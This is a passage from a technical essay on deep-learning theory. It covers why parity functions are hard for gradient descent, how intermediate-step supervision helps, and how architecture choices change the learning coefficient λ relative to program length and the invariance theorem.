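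A learner that looks at individual examples can do far better. Each example is a linear equation in which the chosen bits add up to the label, counting 1 + 1 as 0. *Gaussian elimination*, the school algebra method for solving such equations, recovers the subset. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, state that it needs about d examples and d³ steps for d bits. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%.

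This gap depends on clean labels. If a few labels are wrong, the equations contradict each other and elimination fails. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that every known algorithm for learning noisy parities of k out of d bits has a running time that is a power of d, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k.

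The barrier to gradient descent is also not absolute. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, say that the near-constant gradient gives a strong intuition for the barrier but does not prove it, since the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual inputs. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) describes a network that learns parity by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each gradient from a few examples). Its "extremely unnatural" architecture makes training simulate Gaussian elimination. The same paper notes that statistical-query bounds assume errors chosen by an adversary, while the errors in real training are random, and that the bounds give wrong predictions for some other problems. The bounds are good evidence about ordinary networks, but they do not show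 that every network must fail.

### When only a few bits matter

If only k of the d bits matter and k is small, the search is much easier. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, compared with about a billion subsets of any size. In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such *sparse* parities, including two-layer networks, networks with a single sine-wave unit, and transformers, with d up to 30 and k from 2 to 4. With a suitable learning rate, fifteen configurations learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials, even with only one example per step. Transformers and the narrowest two-layer networks needed at least 16 examples per step.

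The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k. The exponent increased for larger d, so one can't extrapolate very far from the small cases.

Barak and colleagues explain the success using a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. For a suitable loss, the gradient for each weight is half the correlation between the majority function and a parity. That parity is over the other k − 1 relevant bits if the weight belongs to a relevant bit, and over k + 1 bits otherwise. When k is small, majority correlates more strongly with the parity of fewer bits, so the relevant weights have larger gradients.

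For d = 31, the parities with k = 4 and k = 16 both have very short programs. With k = 4, the gradient has size 0.0025 for a relevant bit and 0.00028 for an irrelevant one, and averaging over about 80,000 examples reduces the random error to 0.0025. With k = 16, the gradient for a relevant bit is only 0.0000032, and reducing the random error to that size takes about 49 billion examples.

During training, the relevant weights grow steadily, but the loss stays almost flat until they are larger than all the irrelevant ones, and then it drops suddenly. For an idealised network with k of at least 3, Barak and colleagues prove that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training.

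They also tested whether the networks were finding the answer by random guessing. Random guessing would succeed most often at the start of training, but none of a million runs succeeded then. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples were drawn. Independent random guessing in each unit would also have made learning time fall in proportion to width, but in very wide networks it did not.

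Later work is consistent with this picture and adds further requirements for training. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives lower bounds of order d^k queries, or d^(k−1) examples, for statistical-query learners of a parity on k out of d bits. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, that is on the order of a million examples, although naming the subset takes only about 27 bits. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) finds a similar requirement for network width. For a fixed k above 2, a sparse parity can be simple to represent once it is known, yet need a much wider network before noisy gradients contain any information about it. Below that width, different targets can produce the same record of all-zero gradients.

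### Training on the intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training networks on sets of k small images of sloping lines. The target was whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. A network trained only on the final answer learned much more slowly than one that was also given the direction of each line, and once k was large enough, the network trained only on the final answer made no progress.

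Kim and Suzuki study the same effect in a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate results that a model writes before its answer. They assume k is a power of 2, write the bits as 1 and −1, and multiply the relevant bits in pairs, then the products in pairs, until one number is left. With 32 relevant bits out of 64, this takes 31 multiplications. Their one-layer transformer runs repeatedly and adds these products to the sequence. At each step, its attention must select two earlier values, and a fixed function then turns their average into their product.

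They prove three results:

- If the loss covers only the final answer and k grows in proportion to d, then for some small errors in the gradients, no iterative method does noticeably better than a network that always outputs zero, within a limited number of steps. The limit is exponential in d if there are exponentially many examples, and polynomial if there are polynomially many.
- If the loss covers every step and the network receives the correct earlier values during training (*teacher forcing*), a single gradient step is enough. It takes slightly more than d² examples.
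- If the network has to generate the earlier values itself, log₂ k gradient steps are enough, provided that it blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce informative values. It checks this on extra inputs without labels.

Training on the steps replaces one large search with many small ones. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 of 64 bits. Each multiplication uses a pair chosen from at most 94 earlier values, so there are at most 4,371 pairs to consider, and the loss shows separately for each multiplication whether its pair is right.

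The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits each, with k equal to 8, 16 or 32. The network trained only on final answers stalled almost immediately, with outputs near zero, and replacing the repeated layer with a multilayer transformer did not help. A network trained on its own generated steps, without the consistency check, got better at the steps but never at the final answer. Networks trained with either teacher forcing or the consistency check solved the problem.

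The network that failed also ran k − 1 times on each input, so it could have carried out the same computation as the one that succeeded with teacher forcing. The function and K(f) were also the same. The networks differed in their supervision, and teacher forcing provides a good deal of information about the subset.

The volume of good weights can't explain the difference either. If every step is nearly right, the final answer is too, so weights with a low loss on the steps also have a low loss on the answer, up to a constant factor in the tolerance. Adding the steps to the loss can therefore only shrink the target region, yet gradient descent reaches it.

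Writing out 31 products is arguably a different task from answering at once, but a network can also be trained to answer at once. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a network with log₂ k layers, one for each round of multiplications. The network first trains with all the steps visible, and each later stage replaces one more round with zeros, until the network has to compute the parity in a single pass. This takes log₂ k stages and a number of examples polynomial in the input length. Experiments on multi-layer transformers agree with the theory, and the deeper layers gradually take over the intermediate steps.

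Huang and colleagues write that a chain of thought helps by making "expressible solutions reachable". The proof relies on special design choices, including weights rounded to whole numbers and an attention mask that follows the rounds of multiplication. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) instead removes the steps one at a time, for 9 relevant bits out of 20, and finds that attention gradually concentrates on those bits.

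Without such a schedule, a network may never learn to skip the steps. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to write out a chain computed parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but fell to chance when the chain was erased. Other transformers in the study, which wrote no chain but received running targets during training, solved the task in 15 of 18 runs.

The form of the supervision matters as well as its presence. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of k out of 100 bits, with k set to 50, 75 or 90. When the steps in every example covered the bits in the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on k. When the order varied at random, it grew almost in proportion to k, though learning was still easier than with no steps. Rewarding only the final answer brings back the original difficulty. *When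 Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies a model that goes through the bits and decides whether to include each one. It finds that learning may take exponential time, because a partly correct selection earns no more reward than a wrong one.

### What a Bayesian learner would do

If gradient descent fails to learn parity, that is evidence about optimisation but tells us little about λ or the posterior. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify, at a suitable tolerance, the weights that compute some 30-bit parity. Weights that give each label probability 1/2 lose one bit per example, so the parity weights have more posterior probability than they do after about 1,000 examples. This comparison leaves out weights that fit the examples in some other way. By the earlier estimate, a gradient learner needs about a billion examples to detect the signal.

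An ideal Bayesian learner would find parity, but a practical approximation might not, because that posterior is hard to compute. Drawing weights at random until one lands in a region with a share of 2^(−1,000) would take about 2^1,000 attempts, and samplers that move in small steps depend on the same uninformative gradients.

People disagree about how closely ordinary training resembles Bayesian sampling. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse rejects the common complaint that the theory models networks as Bayesian learners, because he thinks gradient descent is similar enough in practice. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reported that two variants of SGD found functions about as often as uniform sampling of the weights that fit the data, though its appendix also discusses possible divergences. In *Is SGD a Bayesian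 sampler?*, Mingard (2020) compared the probability that SGD finds a function with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, across a range of architectures and datasets. He concludes that the posterior mostly determines which functions SGD finds, with smaller differences that depend on training settings.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong claim, that training draws samples from the posterior, "likely false" for real networks. Adding the right amount of noise to gradient descent, a method called Langevin dynamics, makes it sample from the posterior, but only with unrealistically long running times. Ordinary SGD has the further problem that its distribution over weights is not Bayesian at small scales.

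These positions conflict less than they seem to. Mingard's comparison includes only functions that fit the training set, so it leaves out training runs that fail to fit the data. SGD could roughly match the posterior's probabilities whenever it fits the data and still never reach a parity that the posterior favours. The sparse-parity experiments also show that successful training need not work like sampling, since the networks improved steadily along a path that their starting weights largely determined.

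Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* similarly suggests that SGD's biases may steer training towards simple solutions built from parts. On this view, a short program is easy to learn if there is a path to it along which each partial program lowers the loss. Majority has such a path, but a large random parity does not. Supplying part of the answer can shorten the path. If a learner already has one of the three relevant bits of a parity, only a two-bit parity remains, and the number of examples needed falls from at least the order of d² to roughly the order of d.

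Furman also argues that whether a network can learn something should depend mainly on the parameter-function map, because the rest of the loss is simple and similar for every architecture. He says this argument is not conclusive, and random parities are a clear exception, since the bound on their gradients holds for every map.

Networks trained by gradually removing the steps could help separate reachability from degeneracy. They compute parity in one pass, so one could estimate λ around their weights, using the ordinary loss on the final answer, and compare it with the estimate for a majority network of the same architecture. If the two were similar, the difficulty of learning parity in that architecture would come from the route to the solution, not from a high λ. If λ were much higher for parity, a Bayesian learner would be biased against the parity solution regardless of the route.

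## Does the choice of architecture matter more than the choice of machine?

An estimate of λ for a parity network would apply only to that network's architecture. In the debate under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse calls it a "type error" to say that a function has low λ, because the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low λ in another. Program length also depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much that choice can matter. It is unclear whether anything similar limits the effect of the architecture on λ.

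Even in a network with one weight, changing the architecture can change λ while adding little to the description length. Suppose the best predictor is the zero function. If f(x) = w·x, then E is proportional to w² and λ = 1/2. If f(x) = w^k·x, then E is proportional to w^(2k) and λ = 1/(2k). For odd k, both networks compute the same functions, and a description of the second is longer only by the few bits that specify k.

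The change affects some functions more than others. The function f(x) = x is obtained at w = 1, where w^k has a nonzero derivative, so its λ is 1/2 for every k. Suppose w ranges from −2 to 2, E is exactly the squared error in the slope, and the tolerance is one in a million. With k = 1, the zero function and f(x) = x each take about 11 bits to specify. With k = 3, the zero function takes 4.3 bits and f(x) = x takes 12.6.

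Lau and colleagues give an example in which the two functions have very different program lengths. Their model is

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

where w lies between 0 and 1, f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has λ = 1/2 and the table has λ = 1/16. If we replace w⁸ with 1 − (1−w)⁸, the model still computes exactly the same functions, but now the identity has λ = 1/16 and the table has λ = 1/2. Both versions contain the table, so the difference in λ has nothing to do with where the long description is stored.

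### Splitting a matrix into factors

Lau and colleagues call their own example contrived. Adding layers to a linear network is a more natural change. A linear map from ten inputs to ten outputs is a 10-by-10 matrix. If the network stores this matrix directly and the inputs vary in all ten directions, E is quadratic in all 100 weights, so λ = 50 for every map.

Now suppose the network multiplies two 10-by-10 matrices. It has 200 weights but can compute only the functions that a single 10-by-10 matrix can. λ then depends on the *rank* of the target map (the number of independent directions in its output), according to the formula in Aoyagi (2025), *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. We can use this formula to calculate λ for several ranks and depths.

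| Rank of the target map | One matrix | Two factors | Three factors | Ten or more factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the zero map) | 50 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 36.5 | 32 |
| 5 | 50 | 47 | 46 | 45 |
| 10 (such as the identity) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

We can check the value 37.5 by counting. The most common way for the product of two 10-by-10 matrices to be zero is for the first to have rank 5 and the second to ignore the five directions the first can output. A 10-by-10 matrix of rank 5 has 75 degrees of freedom, and one that ignores five given directions has 50, so 125 of the 200 parameter dimensions are free. The other 75 contribute 1/2 each, which gives 37.5.

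With a million samples, the reduction of 12.5 in λ means that learning the zero map takes 12.5 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 249, fewer bits in the two-factor network than in the single matrix, apart from constants. Learning the identity takes the same number of bits in both, although its program is also very short.

The table also shows that λ in these networks follows rank rather than program length. A random rank-one map has 19 independent numbers, so at 16 bits each its shortest program is about 300 bits long. The identity needs only a few bits, yet its λ is higher than the rank-one map's in every factored network. A random map of rank 10 has the same λ as the identity at every depth.

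Aoyagi argues that λ falls as layers are added, and that this helps explain why deep linear networks work well. In our example, how much λ falls depends on the target, and it doesn't fall at all when the target has full rank. Lau and colleagues calculated λ for many randomly generated linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, and found that it fell with depth even though the number of weights rose. But they chose each target's rank at random, up to the width of the network's narrowest layer. That layer tends to be narrower in deeper networks, so part of the fall probably comes from lower-rank targets.

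Beyond ten factors, λ for the zero map stays at 27.5, but the multiplicity m keeps rising, from 1 with ten factors to 101 with twenty. With twenty factors and a million samples, the m term in the free energy would subtract about 379 bits from a λ term of about 548, so λ alone would be a poor measure of the effect of adding layers.

*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes that the deep linear results assume a target that the network can represent exactly. Changing the architecture can violate this assumption. If the layer between the two matrices has only five units, λ for the zero map falls to 22, but no setting of the weights computes the identity. A universal machine, by contrast, can compute everything that any other universal machine can.

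Aoyagi's paper also shows that giving every layer a bias raises λ by 1/2 for each output, whatever the depth, because the biases combine into a single shift of the output. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the paper divides the hidden units into groups, treats each group as a two-factor linear network, and adds the groups' λ values. The effect of factoring a matrix therefore extends beyond purely linear networks.

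### Why some changes leave λ alone

In Lau and colleagues' proof, a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse does not change λ because, near a solution, it scales the volume of every small region by a factor between two positive constants. The volume of weights with excess loss below ε therefore changes by at most a constant factor, which affects c but not λ or m. Graziani describes the same fact by treating the local scaling factor as part of the prior.

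The change from v to w³ is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. The interval within one millionth of v = 0 corresponds to the interval within one hundredth of w = 0, which is 10,000 times wider. As the first interval shrinks, this ratio grows without limit, so λ changes. Near w = 1, the stretching factor is close to 3 and the inverse is smooth, so λ for f(x) = x does not change.

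This change of architecture is equivalent to a change of prior. If w is uniform between −1 and 1, then v = w³ has a probability density proportional to |v|^(−2/3), which is infinite at v = 0. Aoyagi proves that a prior does not affect λ if it is smooth and positive at the solution, but this prior is not smooth at v = 0. An architecture can therefore lower a function's λ by making the prior density unbounded near that function.

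Extra weights alone do not lower λ. A network that adds two 10-by-10 matrices A and B instead of multiplying them also has 200 weights, but its λ is 50 for every map, because we can use the entries of A + B and of B as coordinates, and only the 100 entries of A + B affect the loss. For the product, we can use the entries of A·B and of B as coordinates near an invertible map, because we can recover A smoothly from A·B and B there. This doesn't work near the zero map, because at least one of the two matrices is not invertible.

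### Convolutional networks with and without skip connections

Convolutional networks, widely used for images, apply the same small filters at every position. Some also have *skip connections*, which carry a signal around one or more layers and add it back afterwards. *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) gives upper bounds on λ when a network with skip connections learns from data generated by a smaller one.

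Without skip connections, every extra layer needs specific weight values to pass the signal on. If the signal has H channels, each filter has 9H weights and a bias, so the bound on λ rises by (9H + 1)·H/2 per extra layer. With skip connections, the signal can bypass the extra layers, and the bound depends only on the number of parameters in the smaller network that generated the data.

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested this with H = 2, where each extra layer without a skip connection raises the bound by 19. They trained networks of several depths on data generated by the same small network and sampled their weights with Langevin dynamics. For large n, the expected excess loss multiplied by n should equal λ.

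| Convolutional layers | Skip connections | Half the number of weights | Upper bound on λ | Measured n × excess loss (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 25 | 13 | 16.0 (1.9) |
| 3 | no | 99 | 32 | 10.0 (0.9) |
| 4 | no | 173 | 51 | 58.4 (2.3) |
| 3 | yes | 99 | 13 | 11.4 (2.3) |
| 4 | yes | 173 | 13 | 15.6 (1.2) |

The measurements fit the predicted pattern only roughly. The four-layer network without skip connections did much worse than the one with them, as the bounds suggest. But the three-layer network without skip connections did better than the two-layer one, and three of the five measurements lie above their upper bounds. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this to the sampler, which may need much longer runs to converge in large networks. A rising upper bound also doesn't prove that λ itself rises.

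If the bounds are close to the true values, two extra layers without skip connections raise λ by 38, which amounts to about 757 bits with a million samples. Adding skip connections removes this increase. A program that describes the architecture needs only a few more bits with or without skip connections, and K(f) does not change.

### How large the machine's constant can be

The invariance theorem bounds the effect of changing machines by one constant C, which holds for every function and does not grow with the amount of data, n. Replacing a single matrix with a product of two lowers the free energy, to leading order, by 12.5·log₂ n bits for the zero map, 10·log₂ n bits for a rank-one map, and nothing for the identity. No constant can bound the effect of this change, because the reduction for the zero map keeps growing with n.

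However, C can be so large that the theorem is not useful. For example, we can choose a string s of a million coin tosses and build a machine V that reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 0, V prints s and stops. If it is 1, V runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine U. V is also universal, and its shortest program for s is one bit long, while the shortest on U is almost certainly about a million bits long. Every other string needs at most one more bit on V than on U. The theorem still holds for U and V, but C is about a million.

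With a longer table of codes, V could assign short programs to any finite list of functions in any order. A change of machine can therefore reverse the ranking of any two functions, as the swapped version of Lau and colleagues' example does. Excluding such machines because their own descriptions are long would require a prior choice of reference machine, since the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it.

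Even natural machines can have a C that is large compared with the complexity of the functions of interest. Suppose an interpreter for one machine in the language of another takes 10,000 bits. A yes-or-no function of ten input bits has a table of 1,024 answers, so its complexity on any ordinary machine is at most slightly more than 1,024 bits. The two machines could then rank all of these functions differently without violating the theorem.

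Which choice matters more therefore depends on the size of the network. For 10-by-10 maps, the change in λ would not amount to 10,000 bits until there were about 2^800 samples, so the choice of machine could easily matter more. For 1,000-by-1,000 maps, splitting the matrix into two factors lowers λ for the zero map from 500,000 to 375,000. With a million samples, this amounts to about 2.5 million bits, far more than the interpreter.

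The choice of machine matters less as programs get longer, since a 10,000-bit interpreter is a negligible fraction of a billion-bit program. But the choice of architecture can have a relative effect that does not shrink as networks grow. For example, splitting a square matrix into two factors lowers λ for the zero map by about a quarter, whatever the size of the matrix.

A weaker version of invariance holds for computers with limited time and memory. In his essay for Goodfire AI, Bushnaq shows that a learner that tries all programs on one bounded machine can do nearly as well on another if the second machine has enough extra time and memory to simulate the first. The learner's total error can then rise by the length of the simulator.

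### Looking for an invariance theorem for networks

One commenter on Skalse's post compared an architecture to a universal machine. Generic symmetries can shift every λ in an architecture by the same amount, so the commenter thought only λ relative to the architecture's maximum should matter. The commenter also offered a "wild conjecture" that, for any true distribution, the values of λ in two architectures should agree to within a constant c after applying some monotonic function to both.

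Skalse objected that this is trivially true. If the weights lie in a bounded region, λ has a minimum and a maximum in each architecture, so a large enough c always works. In the table of linear maps, every λ lies between 27.5 and 50, so any two values differ by at most 22.5. That bound would hold even if two architectures ranked the maps in opposite orders.

The commenter replied that perhaps the monotonic function should have to range over all real numbers. This does not obviously help, because the 10-by-10 maps have only eleven possible ranks, so λ takes at most eleven values at a given depth. Any function that is finite at those values stays within some constant. For the conjecture to be substantial, a single c would have to hold for a family of networks of unlimited size, just as a single C holds for programs of every length in the invariance theorem.

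A stricter version would require λ in one architecture to be an increasing function of λ in the other. Two-factor and three-factor linear networks meet this requirement, because λ rises with rank in both. A single matrix and a two-factor network don't, because the single matrix gives λ = 50 for every map while the two-factor network gives ten different values. The two versions of Lau and colleagues' example also fail, because the order of λ in one is reversed in the other.

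A defender of the conjecture could exclude these cases as unlike real neural networks. The commenter had in mind *universality* in physics, where many microscopic details of a system don't affect its large-scale behaviour near a critical point. If networks behave this way, their symmetries might determine how they learn, and most other details of the parameter-function map would not matter. Lau and colleagues similarly hope that λ might be partly independent of the model within some broad class of networks, because they think a network's weights seem closer to source code than to tuning constants.

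Skalse doubts that most details are irrelevant. Fully connected and convolutional networks generalise in noticeably different ways, as do transformers and LSTMs (an older design for sequences). He attributes these differences to the networks' parameter-function maps, and thinks such differences could also affect how likely a model is to learn goal-directed behaviour.

Bushnaq's essay takes another approach and compares networks with programs directly. It uses C(w, ε), the number of bits needed to pick out the weights that match a network to within a finite tolerance ε, instead of λ. He states two conjectures:

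- **From networks to programs.** If a network predicts well, a learner that uses a bounded universal machine does about as well. Its extra error is at most C(w, ε), plus the length of a description of the architecture and a cost for the tolerance.
- **From programs to networks.** If a program predicts well, a Bayesian learner that uses a network does about as well. Its extra error is at most the length of the program, plus the number of bits needed to specify the universal machine in the network's weights and a cost for the tolerance.

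If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be little more than a change of programming language. Bushnaq guesses that something like the first is true, because a machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any desired precision. The same kind of reasoning supports the coding bound.

He thinks the conjecture from programs to networks is probably false in general. His definition of a network includes any family of functions with adjustable weights, even polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs. The conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a bounded universal machine, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write a chain of thought. Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be enough, but could not complete a proof for transformers.

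The difficulty is that weights the program does not use are less free than the unused bits after a short program on a universal machine. In one of Bushnaq's attempts, each ReLU unit stores one bit of the program. When the program is short, the spare units can have very negative biases, so they never fire and most of their other weights can vary. But the biases must stay in the range that keeps the units off, and the proof works only if they are completely free.

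Suppose a network has 1,000 such units, and specifying a unit takes 5 bits if it is in use and 1 bit if it is spare and kept off. A 30-bit program uses 30 units, so it takes 150 + 970 = 1,120 bits, and a 31-bit program takes 1,124. A constant could account for the 1,000 bits that all programs share, but each extra bit of program still adds 4 bits. A function whose program is one bit longer would therefore be 16 times rarer instead of twice as rare, and a constant can't correct for this because the gap grows with every added bit.

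A reader suggested that the problem would disappear if every weight stored part of the program. Bushnaq agreed that this would be enough for a proof, apart from the weights that simulate the machine, but thought it might be even harder to achieve. The storage could be inefficient as long as the leftover precision in the weights was free to vary.

Even if this conjecture were proved, λ would not measure program length. In the proposed bound, a smaller tolerance increases the number of bits needed to specify the simulated machine, which is the same for every program, but the program's own length does not depend on the tolerance. If a network reached this bound, a longer program would lower the constant in the volume law without changing the rate at which the volume shrinks.

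### How much real architectures differ

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of architecture in untrained networks. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways. The measures were the average frequency of the waves that make up the function, the average order of the polynomials that make it up, and how much Lempel–Ziv compression shortened the list of outputs. All three correlated closely.

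With ReLU units, almost all the random networks computed functions of low complexity, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Mingard and colleagues later found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU networks.

Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size for every type of unit. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity, but changing the width had no effect. Skip connections kept complexity low at any depth because the signal could bypass the nonlinear units. This is consistent with Nagayasu and Watanabe's bounds, which also stop growing with depth when the network has skip connections.

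Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set only each wave's size and phase. With random weights, its outputs look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

Replacing ReLU with a sine function changes the length of an architecture's description by only a few bits, so the coding bound is almost the same for all these networks and does not predict how they differ.

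These experiments are direct evidence that architecture affects which functions fill the weight space, but they didn't measure λ. They also can't show how architecture affects the bias towards short programs, because a function with high frequencies can still have a short program. Modular arithmetic has one, yet Teney and colleagues class it as complex, and they report that a network biased towards higher complexity can learn such tasks better than a standard one.
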